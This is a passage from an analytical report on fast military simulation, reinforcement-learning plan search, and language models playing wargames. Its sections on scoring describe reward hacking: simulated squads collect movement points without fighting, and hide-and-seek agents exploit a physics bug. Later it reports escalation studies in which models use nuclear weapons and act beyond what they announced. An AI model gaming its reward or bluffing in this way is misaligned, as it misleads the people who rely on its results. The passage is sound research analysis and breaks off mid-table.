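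The US Department of the Air Force's *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2026), the text of its request to industry with a later update, asks for tools "ideally accelerating simulation processes up to 10,000x real-time". The figure is the speed of one run, which Air & Space Forces Magazine mistook for the number of simulations for each decision. A Royal Australian Air Force study page described a system that "can operate" at this speed, as if it already existed, but the speed is still an aim. Neither the US Air Force's account of GE 26 nor the slides in its *WarMatrix* give a measured run speed.

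The Xi'an researchers' figure of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds describes a batch, and it is even harder to interpret. Reuters reported that the system assessed the scenarios, which the researchers said would take human planners 48 hours. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) uses "simulate" in its headline and "generated" in the summary line beneath it. Generating a situation, simulating a battle and assessing the result are three different tasks. The human baseline is also odd, because it allows only about 17 seconds per scenario. No staff can weigh a battle plan that quickly, so the task was probably a small one.

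Games with human players are far slower. At GE 26, players got through just over six game days in two weeks, about half the speed of real time. Faster computers would not have helped much, because the players still had to confer. Detailed computer models can even make the timing harder. Compton and colleagues explain that umpires traditionally settle a move during a pause, usually overnight, but these models need a lot of processing time and also stop mid-run for human decisions. The control team may then have to work continuously to have results ready when the players need them.

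AFSIM can work in both ways. *AFSIM's pseudo-realtime hybrid simulation software design* (Thompson and Hodson, 2022) describes one mode for simulations with human participants, which advances in regular frames, and another for simulations without them, which jumps between events. In its request, the Air Force similarly asks for one mode with people in the loop, to observe how they improvise, and another with people on the loop, for "broad exploration". Runs at thousands of times real time must use the second kind of mode, because nobody can make a considered decision when a simulated hour lasts a third of a second.

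How quickly a simulation must finish depends on the decision it supports. In Air Force experiments in Nevada, people typically took about 19 minutes to settle on a course of action and software took less than one, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. A batch of runs that takes 43 minutes would arrive too late for those crews, but would hardly delay a planner choosing which aircraft to buy in 2035. If the planner's study takes 90 days and the computers are busy for nine of them, even an instant simulation would save only a tenth of the time. People spend the rest building the scenario, checking the data and arguing about what the results mean.

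### Jumping to the next event

Speed matters most for programs that learn from experience. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes OpSim, a military simulator that runs much faster than real time. One of its missions would take eight hours in real time. At that speed, a reinforcement learning program that needed 100,000 such missions would have to train for about 91 years.

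The simplest simulations move a clock forward in fixed steps, such as one second, and update everything at each step. Small steps make the simulation slow, and NCRM's *Agent Based Modelling for Social Research* points out that nothing happens in many of them. A discrete-event simulation skips the empty steps. It keeps a list of future events in time order, goes straight to the next one, updates whatever that event changes, and adds any new events that follow from it.

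Buss and Sánchez (2005), in *Simple Movement and Detection in Discrete Event Simulation*, show how this works for a moving ship. The program does not store the ship's current position. It stores where the ship started, when it set off and its velocity, and calculates the position only when something needs it. If the ship starts at position *x* relative to a radar and moves at constant velocity *v*, it crosses the edge of the radar's range *R* when

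‖*x* + *vt*‖ = *R*.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *t*. When the ship starts outside the range and later passes through it, the smaller solution is the time it enters and the larger is the time it leaves.

If a ship is 50 km west and 18 km north of a radar with a range of 30 km and heads east at 40 km/h, it enters the radar's range after 39 minutes and leaves after 111. A program with one-second steps would check the distance 2,340 times before the ship came into range. The discrete-event program solves one equation and schedules two events, the ship's entry and exit. If the ship turns, the program cancels those events and solves the equation again.

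The method works only when a formula can describe how things move, so programmers break a curved path into straight pieces. It also saves less time as the battle gets busier, because each time a ship turns, the program may have to recalculate when that ship will meet each sensor. With 10,000 ships, aircraft and vehicles, there are nearly 50 million pairs, although a good program can ignore most of them.

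The gain in speed need not reduce accuracy. If the clock moves in ten-second steps, a missile that travels one kilometre a second covers ten kilometres between checks, so it can cross the edge of a radar's coverage without the program registering it. *The Effects of Time Advance Mechanism on Simple Agent Behaviors* (Al Rowaei, Buss and Leiberman, 2011) found that fixed steps could make detection less accurate and even stop simulated agents from reaching their destinations. *The effect of time-advance mechanism in modeling and simulation* (Alrowaie, 2011) found that the choice of time-advance method could change a simulation's output enough to change the resulting recommendations, a risk that the modellers often could not see.

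### Coarser models and surrogates

A programmer can also speed up a simulation by leaving out detail. Instead of following 500 tanks, a simulation can treat them as one unit that loses a certain share of its strength each hour. This is much faster, but the unit can no longer lose because ten of its tanks blocked a bridge. Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1995) ran the same hypothetical battles through models that differed in spatial detail, how they grouped forces and the length of their time steps, and compared the predicted losses and winners. This is a useful check on any fast model, but it requires a slower one.

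Another shortcut is to replace chance with averages, so that one run can stand in for hundreds. Suppose two missiles fly at a ship, each has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and one hit sinks it. The average is one hit, so a model without chance sinks the ship every time. With chance included, both missiles miss in a quarter of cases and the ship survives. *The stochastic versus deterministic argument for combat simulations* (2000) concludes that replacing chance with averages almost always biases the outcome, and gives examples from detection, tracking, queues and losses.

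Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, compared the speed of AFSIM, the video game StarCraft II and their own program, PyReason, which works through if-then rules. In all three, they built the same small game, in which two teams on a grid with mountains tried to reach each other's base. When each agent took only a few actions, PyReason was about as fast as AFSIM. As the number of actions grew, PyReason became several orders of magnitude faster. It was between ten and nearly 1,000 times faster than StarCraft II.

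The researchers then trained policies in PyReason and had them play 500 games in each simulator. The best policy for a single agent won 97.6 per cent of its games in PyReason and all of them in AFSIM. For teams of five, the figures were 79.4 and 79 per cent. Training in the simpler program barely hurt the policies' performance, but this basic game had no shooting and little else for a simpler program to leave out. The result does not show that a policy trained in a simple program would work with AFSIM's detailed radar and missile models.

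A surrogate model is a statistical model or neural network that quickly approximates the output of a slower, more detailed simulation. Analysts run the slow simulation many times with different inputs and fit the surrogate to the results. Buss and Sánchez suggest doing this for a single part of a simulation. An analyst tests a detailed sensor model under many conditions, records how long it takes to find its target, and fits a formula to those times. The faster simulation then draws detection times from the formula. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) used surrogates to train a learning program on a simulated service system. This substantially sped up both training and retraining after conditions changed.

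*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives figures from outside the military. The fastest surrogates calculated one step about 1,100 times faster than the climate model they imitated, with errors of less than a thousandth of a degree. Training ran only a little over 100 times faster, because the learning program and the communication between its parts now took up most of the time. In any simulation, if a task takes 1 per cent of the original running time and nobody speeds it up, the whole simulation can never run more than 100 times faster.

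Combat is probably harder for a surrogate to imitate than average temperature, which changes smoothly. The outcome of a battle can depend on whether one missile hits a carrier, and a surrogate may smooth over the jump between the two outcomes. It may also be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data. Because a surrogate doesn't simulate the battle itself, it can predict the loss of 12 ships but has no record of which ships sank or why. An analyst who wants that record has to go back to the slow simulation.

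### A thousand campaigns and one reader

Running many simulations in parallel is the easiest way to speed up a batch. The runs don't depend on each other, so 100 computers finish them about 100 times faster than one, with no loss of detail. The drawbacks are that the computers cost money and analysts can't learn from one run before starting the next. An analyst who starts 1,000 runs at once and finds a mistake in the first has to repeat them all.

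A 30-day campaign lasts 43,200 minutes, so a simulation running at 10,000 times real time finishes it in about 4.3 minutes. A thousand runs take 72 hours on one machine and about 43 minutes on 100. If a program also writes a 500-word summary of each run, someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 35 hours just to read them all.

With one machine, this reader nearly keeps up. The machine finishes 333 runs a day, and a person can read 230 summaries in eight hours. With 100 machines, a new run arrives every 2.6 seconds, and keeping up would take about 48 people reading at once. Each of them would see about 21 battles. Readers, unlike computers, lose something by dividing the work, because they can't notice that something odd in one battle also happened in a battle someone else read about.

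The Air Force's request describes a tool that pauses the simulation at "key inflection points" and shows the commander visual clusters drawn from "millions of possible branches". Twenty successive either-or choices are enough to produce more than a million branches. One person would need about 17 working years to read a 500-word summary of each of a million branches, so the commander can only see a reduced version of the results.

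### What an average can hide

Analysts usually summarize a batch of runs by taking an average. Suppose they test two plans for defending the strait with a fleet of 20 ships. They run each plan ten times and count the ships lost.

| Plan | Ships lost in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5.5 |
| B | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 20 | 5.0 |

These invented numbers make Plan B look slightly better on average. In nine runs out of ten it is much better, and in the tenth it loses the entire fleet. No run produced its average of five ships. A commander with a second fleet in reserve might reasonably choose Plan B, while one whose country has no other ships might not, but neither can decide from the averages.

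Averages can also mislead in real models of naval combat. Armstrong's *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* compared two versions of a model in which fleets exchange missiles, one that included chance and one that didn't. Both gave similar averages for the number of surviving ships, but the average alone could be highly misleading about how the battle was likely to end. Armstrong also suggests that how much risk a navy should accept depends on its mission.

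Grouping similar runs into clusters can keep the disaster visible. A program that sorts Plan B's runs into two groups by ships lost will put the tenth run in a group of its own. If ten runs in 1,000 are disasters, the program may leave them out, because some clustering methods treat a few isolated cases as noise. The result also depends on how the program measures similarity. If it compares only losses, it will group a fleet that ran out of fuel with one that sailed into a minefield, although the two would need different remedies.

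A few selected runs are easier to understand than a chart, since each can be told as a story. But a typical run of Plan B, in which three ships are lost, gives no hint of danger. Picking runs at random is fairer, but a small sample usually misses rare events. If one run in 100 is a disaster, five random runs will include no disasters about 95 per cent of the time. A reader would need summaries of about 300 runs, which would take more than ten hours to read, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The analyst could show the worst run instead, but the commander would also need to know how often similar runs occurred.

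A language model can summarise the whole batch, but the summary could leave out the run that matters most. "Plan B usually results in the loss of three or four ships" would be an accurate, readable summary of the table, yet it omits that run. The Naval War College's experience with MAGE suggests that this is a practical worry, since its tools had trouble picking out the important developments in a single game. When a model summarises 1,000 summaries, an important detail can be lost either in the summary of a single run or in the summary of the batch.

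### Who picks the runs

Strange runs are often useful because they can expose faults in a simulation's rules or assumptions. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times* (Chretien, 2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into a computer simulation. Chretien, a retired US Army officer who designed the game, wrote the program with help from an AI and ran 1,000 campaigns. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, so convoys drove through mountains. Other runs contained "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. Each time something looked implausible, Chretien found the rule or assumption responsible, corrected it and ran the campaigns again.

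Some decisions that looked irrational made sense once Chretien saw the supply shortages behind them. Chretien could not have distinguished these decisions from faults like the ghost trucks using only a table of win rates, and found the table less valuable than the errors and absurd outcomes. Chretien had written the rules and knew what a normal campaign should look like, but an officer who receives a finished chart from another organisation's simulation has neither advantage.

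In a large headquarters, several people and programs share the choice of runs. A programmer decides what the simulation records, an analyst picks the measure of success, a clustering program forms the groups, and a staff officer chooses three of them for the briefing. The Air Force's request does not define an "inflection point", so whoever defines it will also decide when the commander gets to look. Downes-Martin's point about umpires applies here too, because the people who choose the runs control what everyone else sees of the battle. They may also favour one plan, and a staff that believes in Plan B can honestly describe the tenth run as an outlier.

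One advantage of a war-game that people play only once is that nobody has picked it from a thousand others because it looked good, though its result may be a fluke. Fast simulation can show the commander far more, provided the choice of runs does not favour one answer. Analysts can guard against such bias by setting the selection rule before they see any results. For example, they could show the middle run, the worst run and five chosen at random, each with a note of how many others resemble it. They can also let someone who opposes the plan choose a few.

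The Air Force has asked for "full audit logging", which would let a reader go back to any run that the briefing left out. The log of Plan B would contain the whole tenth battle, but a reader would need some reason to look for it there.

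## Plans found by machine search

A program can find a course of action that no officer wrote. The plan may look odd because the program found something the staff missed, or because the simulation or the scoring is flawed.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, treats a battle as a long series of decisions. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, gives the standard description and applies it to an infantry squad:

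- The state *s* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of both sides' soldiers.
- The action *a* is what a soldier does next, such as taking a step in some direction or firing.
- The transition probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that this action leads to the new situation *s*′. The simulation supplies it through its physics and its random numbers.
- The reward *r* is the number of points the designer attaches to a result.
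- The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

The program tries to maximise the discounted return, which adds up the rewards from now on:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward of 5 counts as 1.8 when it is 100 steps away and as 0.03 when it is 500 steps away. Discounting therefore leads the program to choose plans that succeed early, but it can make a distant success almost worthless.

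A policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. The best policy has the highest average return over all the ways the battle could unfold by chance. The designer does not have to tell the program which actions are good, so the program can find a move the designer would not have considered.

An officer who wants a plan has to run the policy and record what the units do, and another run may produce a different plan. The policy is usually a neural network, and the officer would learn very little from reading the numbers inside it.

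Other programs search for plans directly. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes one that looks for better starting configurations for a ground force by running many simulations in parallel. In some scenarios it can finish during a battle. In others its designers would use an "anytime" algorithm, which a commander can stop at any moment to get the best answer found so far. They have not yet decided how to group the alternatives so that a commander can choose between them.

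### A learned commander with scripted troops

The number of possible moves grows very quickly with the number of units. If each of six units can move to one of six neighbouring hexagons or stay put, their side has 117,649 combinations of moves in a single turn. Army commanders simplify the same problem by telling a company where to go and letting it work out how to get there. Programmers can divide the work in the same way.

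Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, tested a mix of learned and scripted control in Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School. Each side had six or nine units on a board of 100 hexagons with one or two cities. A learned "manager" controlled three units and could send them to any of 49 overlapping areas. Following fixed rules, the units moved towards the area, attacked any enemy within range and fought by a script once they arrived. The manager chose a new area only when all its surviving units had reached the old one.

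Black and Darken compared this hybrid with a fully scripted side and with a program that had to learn every unit's moves. All three played against the same scripted opponent, in 100,000 games for each of five sets of scenarios. The hybrid scored 490 on average, the scripted side about −1 and the fully learned side −603. The hybrid's results ranged from 692 in one set to 13 in another, but it outscored both alternatives in every set.

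This is good evidence that hierarchy helps when computing time is limited. It is weaker evidence that the hybrid fights well in general, because Black and Darken tested each manager on the same scenarios and against the same opponent as in training. The manager may have learned to beat one particular script. The comparison also depends on training having stopped at ten million steps, when the programs were still improving.

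In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so training doesn't rely on a single script. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) used self-play as one stage in training simulated fighter aircraft. The aircraft first practised against an opponent flying to random points, then against one that hunted them, then against copies of themselves. In the last stage, called league play, they met opponents drawn at random from a pool of earlier policies. Some of these attacked, while others manoeuvred or fled.

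League play is meant to stop a program from learning only how to exploit its own habits. The attack policy from the league stage won 64 per cent of F-16 duels against the one from the self-play stage, lost 15 per cent and drew the rest. Some of that advantage may come from longer training.

Selmonaj and colleagues then trained a commander to tell each aircraft whether to attack, defend or manoeuvre into position behind an enemy. Here the aircraft carried out the orders with learned policies instead of scripts. The commander trained in battles of three against three, but in battles of ten against ten its side still won 83 per cent. A program without the hierarchy won none and lost 94 per cent. That program had to learn flying and tactics together, without the staged training, so the difference can't be attributed to the hierarchy alone. The aircraft had only cannon, and fights with long-range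 missiles might go differently.

A useful side effect of hierarchy is that an officer can understand an order such as "move to the northern area" or "defend" far more easily than a list of rudder positions. The officer still can't tell from the order why the program chose it.

### SCEPTER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to apply machine search to whole campaigns through its Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER) programme. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes the aim as finding "novel and surprising" courses of action at machine speed. It gives a search speed of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, with up to 10,000 agents in a scenario. At the higher speed, a 30-day campaign takes 26 seconds to simulate.

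Detailed combat models cannot run nearly that fast, so SCEPTER searches in simplified ones. In 2023, Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* described three contractors' ways of simplifying them. Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with human rules of thumb to narrow the options, much as a driver considers turning left or right instead of every possible angle. Parallax Advanced Research had military experts draw flowcharts of what could happen next. One, by a retired Air Force master sergeant, contained almost a thousand events. BAE Systems ran existing military simulations and used the output to build surrogate models that kept the essentials.

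Marco Pravia of BAE acknowledged that human experts have to decide which details are essential. If they leave out fuel because it rarely mattered in past studies, the search may find a plan that looks excellent but would strand the fleet.

DARPA intends to check a few of the best-scoring plans in detailed simulators and have people review them. Because people can review so few, the programme is also developing numerical measures of a plan's quality. These checks can catch a plan that looks good only in the simplified model, but a good plan that the model wrongly scored as poor never reaches the detailed simulators or the reviewers.

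In 2023 Aaron Kofford, who managed SCEPTER at DARPA, called it "a pretty crazy idea" and said that military planners would judge whether its output was useful. Two contractors have since received money for a second phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reports that BAE's second contract was worth 12 million dollars, after 8.3 million for the first. Charles River Analytics received 9.9 million dollars after a 4-million-dollar first phase that the company described as a success. DARPA planned to spend 39 million dollars in total over three years.

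DARPA and its contractors do not seem to have published a plan that SCEPTER found, or a measured comparison with human planners. This may be partly because the work is classified. SCEPTER's current status is also unclear. According to HigherGov's *Command, Control and Communications Systems*, a summary of budget documents, the budget line that contained SCEPTER fell to zero in the 2026 request. But DARPA was moving the work under that line to new ones, so SCEPTER may not have ended.

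DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning through AI* (2025) answers companies' questions about a project to build faster models for judging plans. Teams of analysts using the existing detailed models can take more than three hours to judge a one-hour plan. DARPA gave 500 seconds for a three-week plan as an example of the speed it wanted. It expected to supply more than 100,000 plans. Even at that speed, judging 100,000 three-week plans would take one computer about 19 months, or 100 computers about six days.

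When the companies asked whether they should include explanations and audit trails, DARPA replied that these were "desirable but not required", although human planners must be able to override the system. It also said it would supply the plans for all sides and did not expect the enemy's behaviour to vary at random. If those plans are fixed in advance, a friendly plan can score well without facing an enemy who adapts to it. Vidra and colleagues exposed this weakness when they let the enemy choose among eight replies.

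A year later DARPA put more weight on human understanding. On 15 May 2026 it invited proposals for *DISCORD*, a new "tactics engine" to implement Ender's Foundry, the Pentagon project to speed up AI-enabled simulation. DISCORD is meant to give commanders a range of different strategies instead of one optimised answer. According to a summary of the solicitation reproduced by FedOps, the work would last 24 months and commanders should be able to validate the results. A range of strategies could help them do so, because a plan that depends on a modelling error may stand out beside plans that do not.

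### AGAMOTTO

AGAMOTTO is a much smaller project at the Army Cyber Institute in West Point, New York. It is for junior leaders in the field, who may have only a few hours to plan and no large staff. Corbett connected the Tactical Assault Kit, a map and planning system that US forces already use, to a simulator called RIDE. A leader can draw a route on the map and watch a simulated squad follow it, or ask the program to find a better plan.

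The prototype could play back a plan by moving a squad along the route its leader had drawn, which is enough to estimate how long the march would take and at what range the shooting would start. But its soldiers could not send scouts ahead, take cover inside buildings or call for artillery, so a plan that relied on any of these would look worse than it should.

To test the search for plans, Corbett placed two squads of about ten soldiers each in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village in the Army's training area at Fort Irwin, California. The friendly squad had to destroy the enemy squad. The program received only the friendly squad's position and the expected position of its objective. It trained on a single graphics card in a $4,000 to $5,000 computer, which a unit could plausibly take with it, and had to finish within six hours.

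The simulator ran at 50 times normal speed, so six hours allowed 300 hours of simulated combat. That is not much for a program that begins by moving at random in a training area of about 1,200 square miles. Early attempts ran for more than eight hours and usually reached the step limit before the policy stabilized.

Corbett then reported five runs that all finished in under four hours. The baseline run included a small "curiosity" bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, and each of the other four changed one setting from that baseline. An episode is one attempt at the mission.

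| Training run | Average reward | Minutes | Enemies killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter time horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1 | 0.5 |

Pure reinforcement learning was too slow at first, and once it met the time limit, none of the runs produced a usable attack. In the three runs with the highest rewards, the squads neither killed anyone nor lost anyone. Corbett thinks the program probably settled too early on behaviour that was better than similar alternatives but far from the best available.

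Corbett now wants to start the search from the leader's own plan. One candidate method trains the program to imitate that plan but ignores the mission's rewards. Another, called advantage-weighted actor-critic, uses the rewards to weight each action in training. The weight is exp(*A*/λ), where *A*, the advantage, is how much better the action does than the average result expected from the same situation. If λ is 1, an action that does one point better than average gets a weight of 2.7, and one that does a point worse gets 0.37.

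Corbett had not yet tested either method on AGAMOTTO. Starting from a human plan should prevent a lot of aimless searching. It may also keep the search close to the leader's original idea, which would make the result easier to follow but less likely to surprise them.

### The price of a soldier

AGAMOTTO's reward table gives 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and takes away 5 for losing the friendly one. Each enemy killed adds 0.45, and each friendly soldier killed costs 0.50. Suppose one plan destroys all ten enemies but loses nine of the squad's ten soldiers. Leaving aside the points for movement, it scores

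5 + (10 × 0.45) − (9 × 0.50) = 5.0.

A safer plan that kills six enemies and loses nobody scores 6 × 0.45 = 2.7. The program would learn to prefer the plan that leaves one soldier alive.

That might be right if the mission were important enough. But the choice depends on the penalty for each lost soldier, which a programmer set at 0.50 points before anyone knew what the mission was. If the penalty were 0.76 points, the safer plan would score higher. The finished plan may show a leader a route, firing positions and nine expected casualties, but it doesn't show that a small change in the penalty would have produced a different recommendation.

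The movement points matter even more. The squad earns 0.002 points for each decision that takes it closer to the enemy and loses 0.0008 for each that takes it farther away. An episode can last 5,000 steps, and there is no penalty for running out of time. If the squad makes one decision per step, it can collect up to 10 points by advancing without fighting, whereas killing all ten enemies without a loss earns 9.5. It would also collect 3 points by stepping back and forth for the whole episode, more than for killing six enemies.

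This could explain why three runs averaged about 8 points without any kills. Discounting would strengthen the effect. Corbett used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so the 5-point bonus for a victory 500 decisions away counts as 0.03, while the movement points along the way count as about 0.2. Corbett does not report what the squads were doing when they earned their points, so confirming this explanation would require a replay.

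The scoring in Black and Darken's game involves a similar choice. Holding the only city for 25 of the 40 phases earns 600 points, as much as destroying an enemy force of six units. This is reasonable if the campaign's aim is to hold the city, but a commander who wanted to destroy the enemy force would need different scoring rules.

Analysts can show how such choices affect the result by scoring the same plans with several sets of values. If the same plan comes first whether losing a soldier subtracts 0.3 points or 3, the exact penalty hardly matters. The commander should set the penalty if the ranking changes.

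### Good surprises and faulty simulators

The best-known surprising move by a machine came from AlphaGo, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind trained partly by having it play against itself. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that some expert commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's developers said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professional players came to admire the move.

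Two games later, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo again played moves that looked very strange. This time they were mistakes, and it lost. A move's strangeness was a poor guide to its quality, even among moves by the same program.

AlphaGo also worked from the complete rules of Go, so a position that won on the computer would win on a real board. Every combat simulation, however, leaves out or misrepresents parts of war, and a program can learn to win by exploiting those flaws.

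In a clear example that OpenAI published in 2019, simulated figures learned hide-and-seek through self-play. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to climb over the walls. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let a figure push itself along even when it was not on the ground. The researchers had not planned this ingenious tactic, and it would not work in a real room.

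The more plans a program searches, the more likely it is to find one that looks better than it is. Suppose a program compares 1,000 plans that all have a 60 per cent chance of winning in the simulation, and tests each in 100 runs. By luck alone, the best-looking plan will win about 75 of its runs. In a fresh batch of 100 runs, it will win about 60. A search also favours plans that benefit from faults in the simulator, and fresh runs in the same simulator don't correct for those.

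A separate simulation can reveal a simulator's mistakes, provided different people built it and used different data. SCEPTER checks plans in a more detailed simulator, which should catch mistakes that came from simplifying. This check is less useful when the simplified model learned from that same simulator, as in BAE's approach. If ships in the detailed simulator wrongly stop when they find an empty harbour, ships in the simplified model may do so too, and a plan that relies on this error will pass in both. DARPA's 2025 project has the same limitation, because it measures a fast model's accuracy against the simulation that the model was built to imitate.

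Analysts can also work out what a plan depends on, then change that part of the scenario. If the plan that leaves a port undefended wins because the empty port draws the enemy fleet into missile range, moving the missiles away should remove the advantage. If the plan still wins, the explanation is wrong, and the analysts should look for something like the harbour fault. Once they find it, they can repair the simulator and run the search again. In hide-and-seek, a rule that figures could push only while standing on the floor would end the box-riding but still let the hiders build shelters.

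Expert reviewers who ask only whether a plan looks sensible will tend to reject good plans that surprise them, as a panel of Go professionals might well have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. They will also tend to approve familiar mistakes. They do better to identify the step on which the plan's success depends and ask whether it could happen outside the simulation. Sometimes they can test this directly, for example by having a squad try to cross a ravine in the four minutes the plan allows.

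## Language models as players and umpires

The search programs in the previous section need a score and thousands of practice battles. A language model can play a war-game it has never practised, with only a written account of its role, the situation and the moves it may make. This makes AI players easy to set up but also sensitive to wording, and a sentence or two can turn a cautious player into an aggressive one.

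### How a model takes a turn

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game for eight imaginary countries named after colours and published the text that their players received. On each of 14 simulated days, a program sends the model playing Purple two pieces of text. The first says that the model decides Purple's foreign and military policy, that its actions will have real-world consequences, and that it may take up to three actions a day and send any number of messages. This text also lists 27 possible actions, from waiting or negotiating trade to a full nuclear attack. The second describes every country's history and aims and reports what has happened so far. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, then names its actions in a format that the program can read.

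All eight countries move at once. The program changes numbers such as military capacity and trade by a fixed amount for each action, and a separate language model, acting as umpire, writes a summary of the consequences. That summary goes into the next day's text, so the designer decides what information about earlier days reaches the players.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows each player a panel with its opponent's last five turns and a list of serious deceptions that fades by about 15 per cent a turn. Fixed rules decide the results, so the game has no umpire. League and Dawson let their players describe moves in their own words. A menu of moves makes games easy to count and compare, but it leaves out anything the designer did not think of and may include a nuclear attack as an option every day. With free text, a player can propose a prisoner exchange or a shared fishing zone,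 but someone then has to judge what the proposal achieves.

### Two experiments from 2024

Rivera and colleagues tested whether models in charge of countries would escalate. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Each game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Each model played each opening ten times, controlling all eight countries in every game.

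To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and gave an action at level *x* a score of

2ˣ − 4.

Peace talks therefore score −2 and a nuclear strike scores 60. A country's score for the day is the total for all its actions.

No model's average escalation score fell significantly over the 14 days in any starting scenario. GPT-3.5 escalated most. In games that began without a crisis, its average score rose from about 10 to 26, and it launched about one nuclear strike per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. In some games the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that reliably predicted these jumps.

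The score can be misleading, though. In the games without an opening crisis, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, even though GPT-4 used no violence and Llama's eight countries took an average of six violent actions per game and sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, and its many mild ones added up.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and were divided into 48 teams. In the scenario, a US carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels, and the president wants, in order of priority, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Each team recommended a first set of actions, learned that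 a new AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and then recommended a second set. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each set-up. One model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team as well as its decisions.

The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. These counts may overstate the similarity, because a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and 48 human teams are too few to detect small differences.

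The simulated discussions were much less convincing than the choices. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to argue. Lamparth and colleagues called the result "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. A sponsor who asked these models to play a cautious enemy and then an aggressive one might therefore have seen little difference between the two.

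The models responded to orders, but not always sensibly. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

All of those models are now obsolete. In February 2026 Payne, of King's College London, reported games between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Their makers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

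The players lead two rival nuclear powers. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, and State Beta has the larger army. On each turn, a player assesses the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicts the opponent's next action, and finally chooses a signal to announce and an action to take. The signal and the action need not match, so Payne could count the bluffs. Both sides act at the same time, and each learns the other's signal only afterwards.

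A player picks its action from 30 descriptions that run from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each description has a number between −95 and 1,000 that the players do not see. Limited nuclear use, for example, is 450. When a player chooses an action at the nuclear end of the scale, there is a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, in which the program replaces the action with one up to three steps higher. Only that player learns that it was an accident.

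The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly 2,400 words a turn. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 54 hours to read it all. The next section discusses whether that reasoning caused the moves.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on nearly three-quarters of turns, and Gemini on half. At low levels of conflict, 84 per cent of Claude's announcements matched its actions. But at middle levels, around the first use of nuclear weapons, 70 per cent of the time it went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in their records but did not adapt.

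In 95 per cent of the games at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, and in 76 per cent at least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The table gives the figures for each model. Wins exclude games a model played against a copy of itself, and the nuclear columns give shares of each model's 14 appearances.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
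|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
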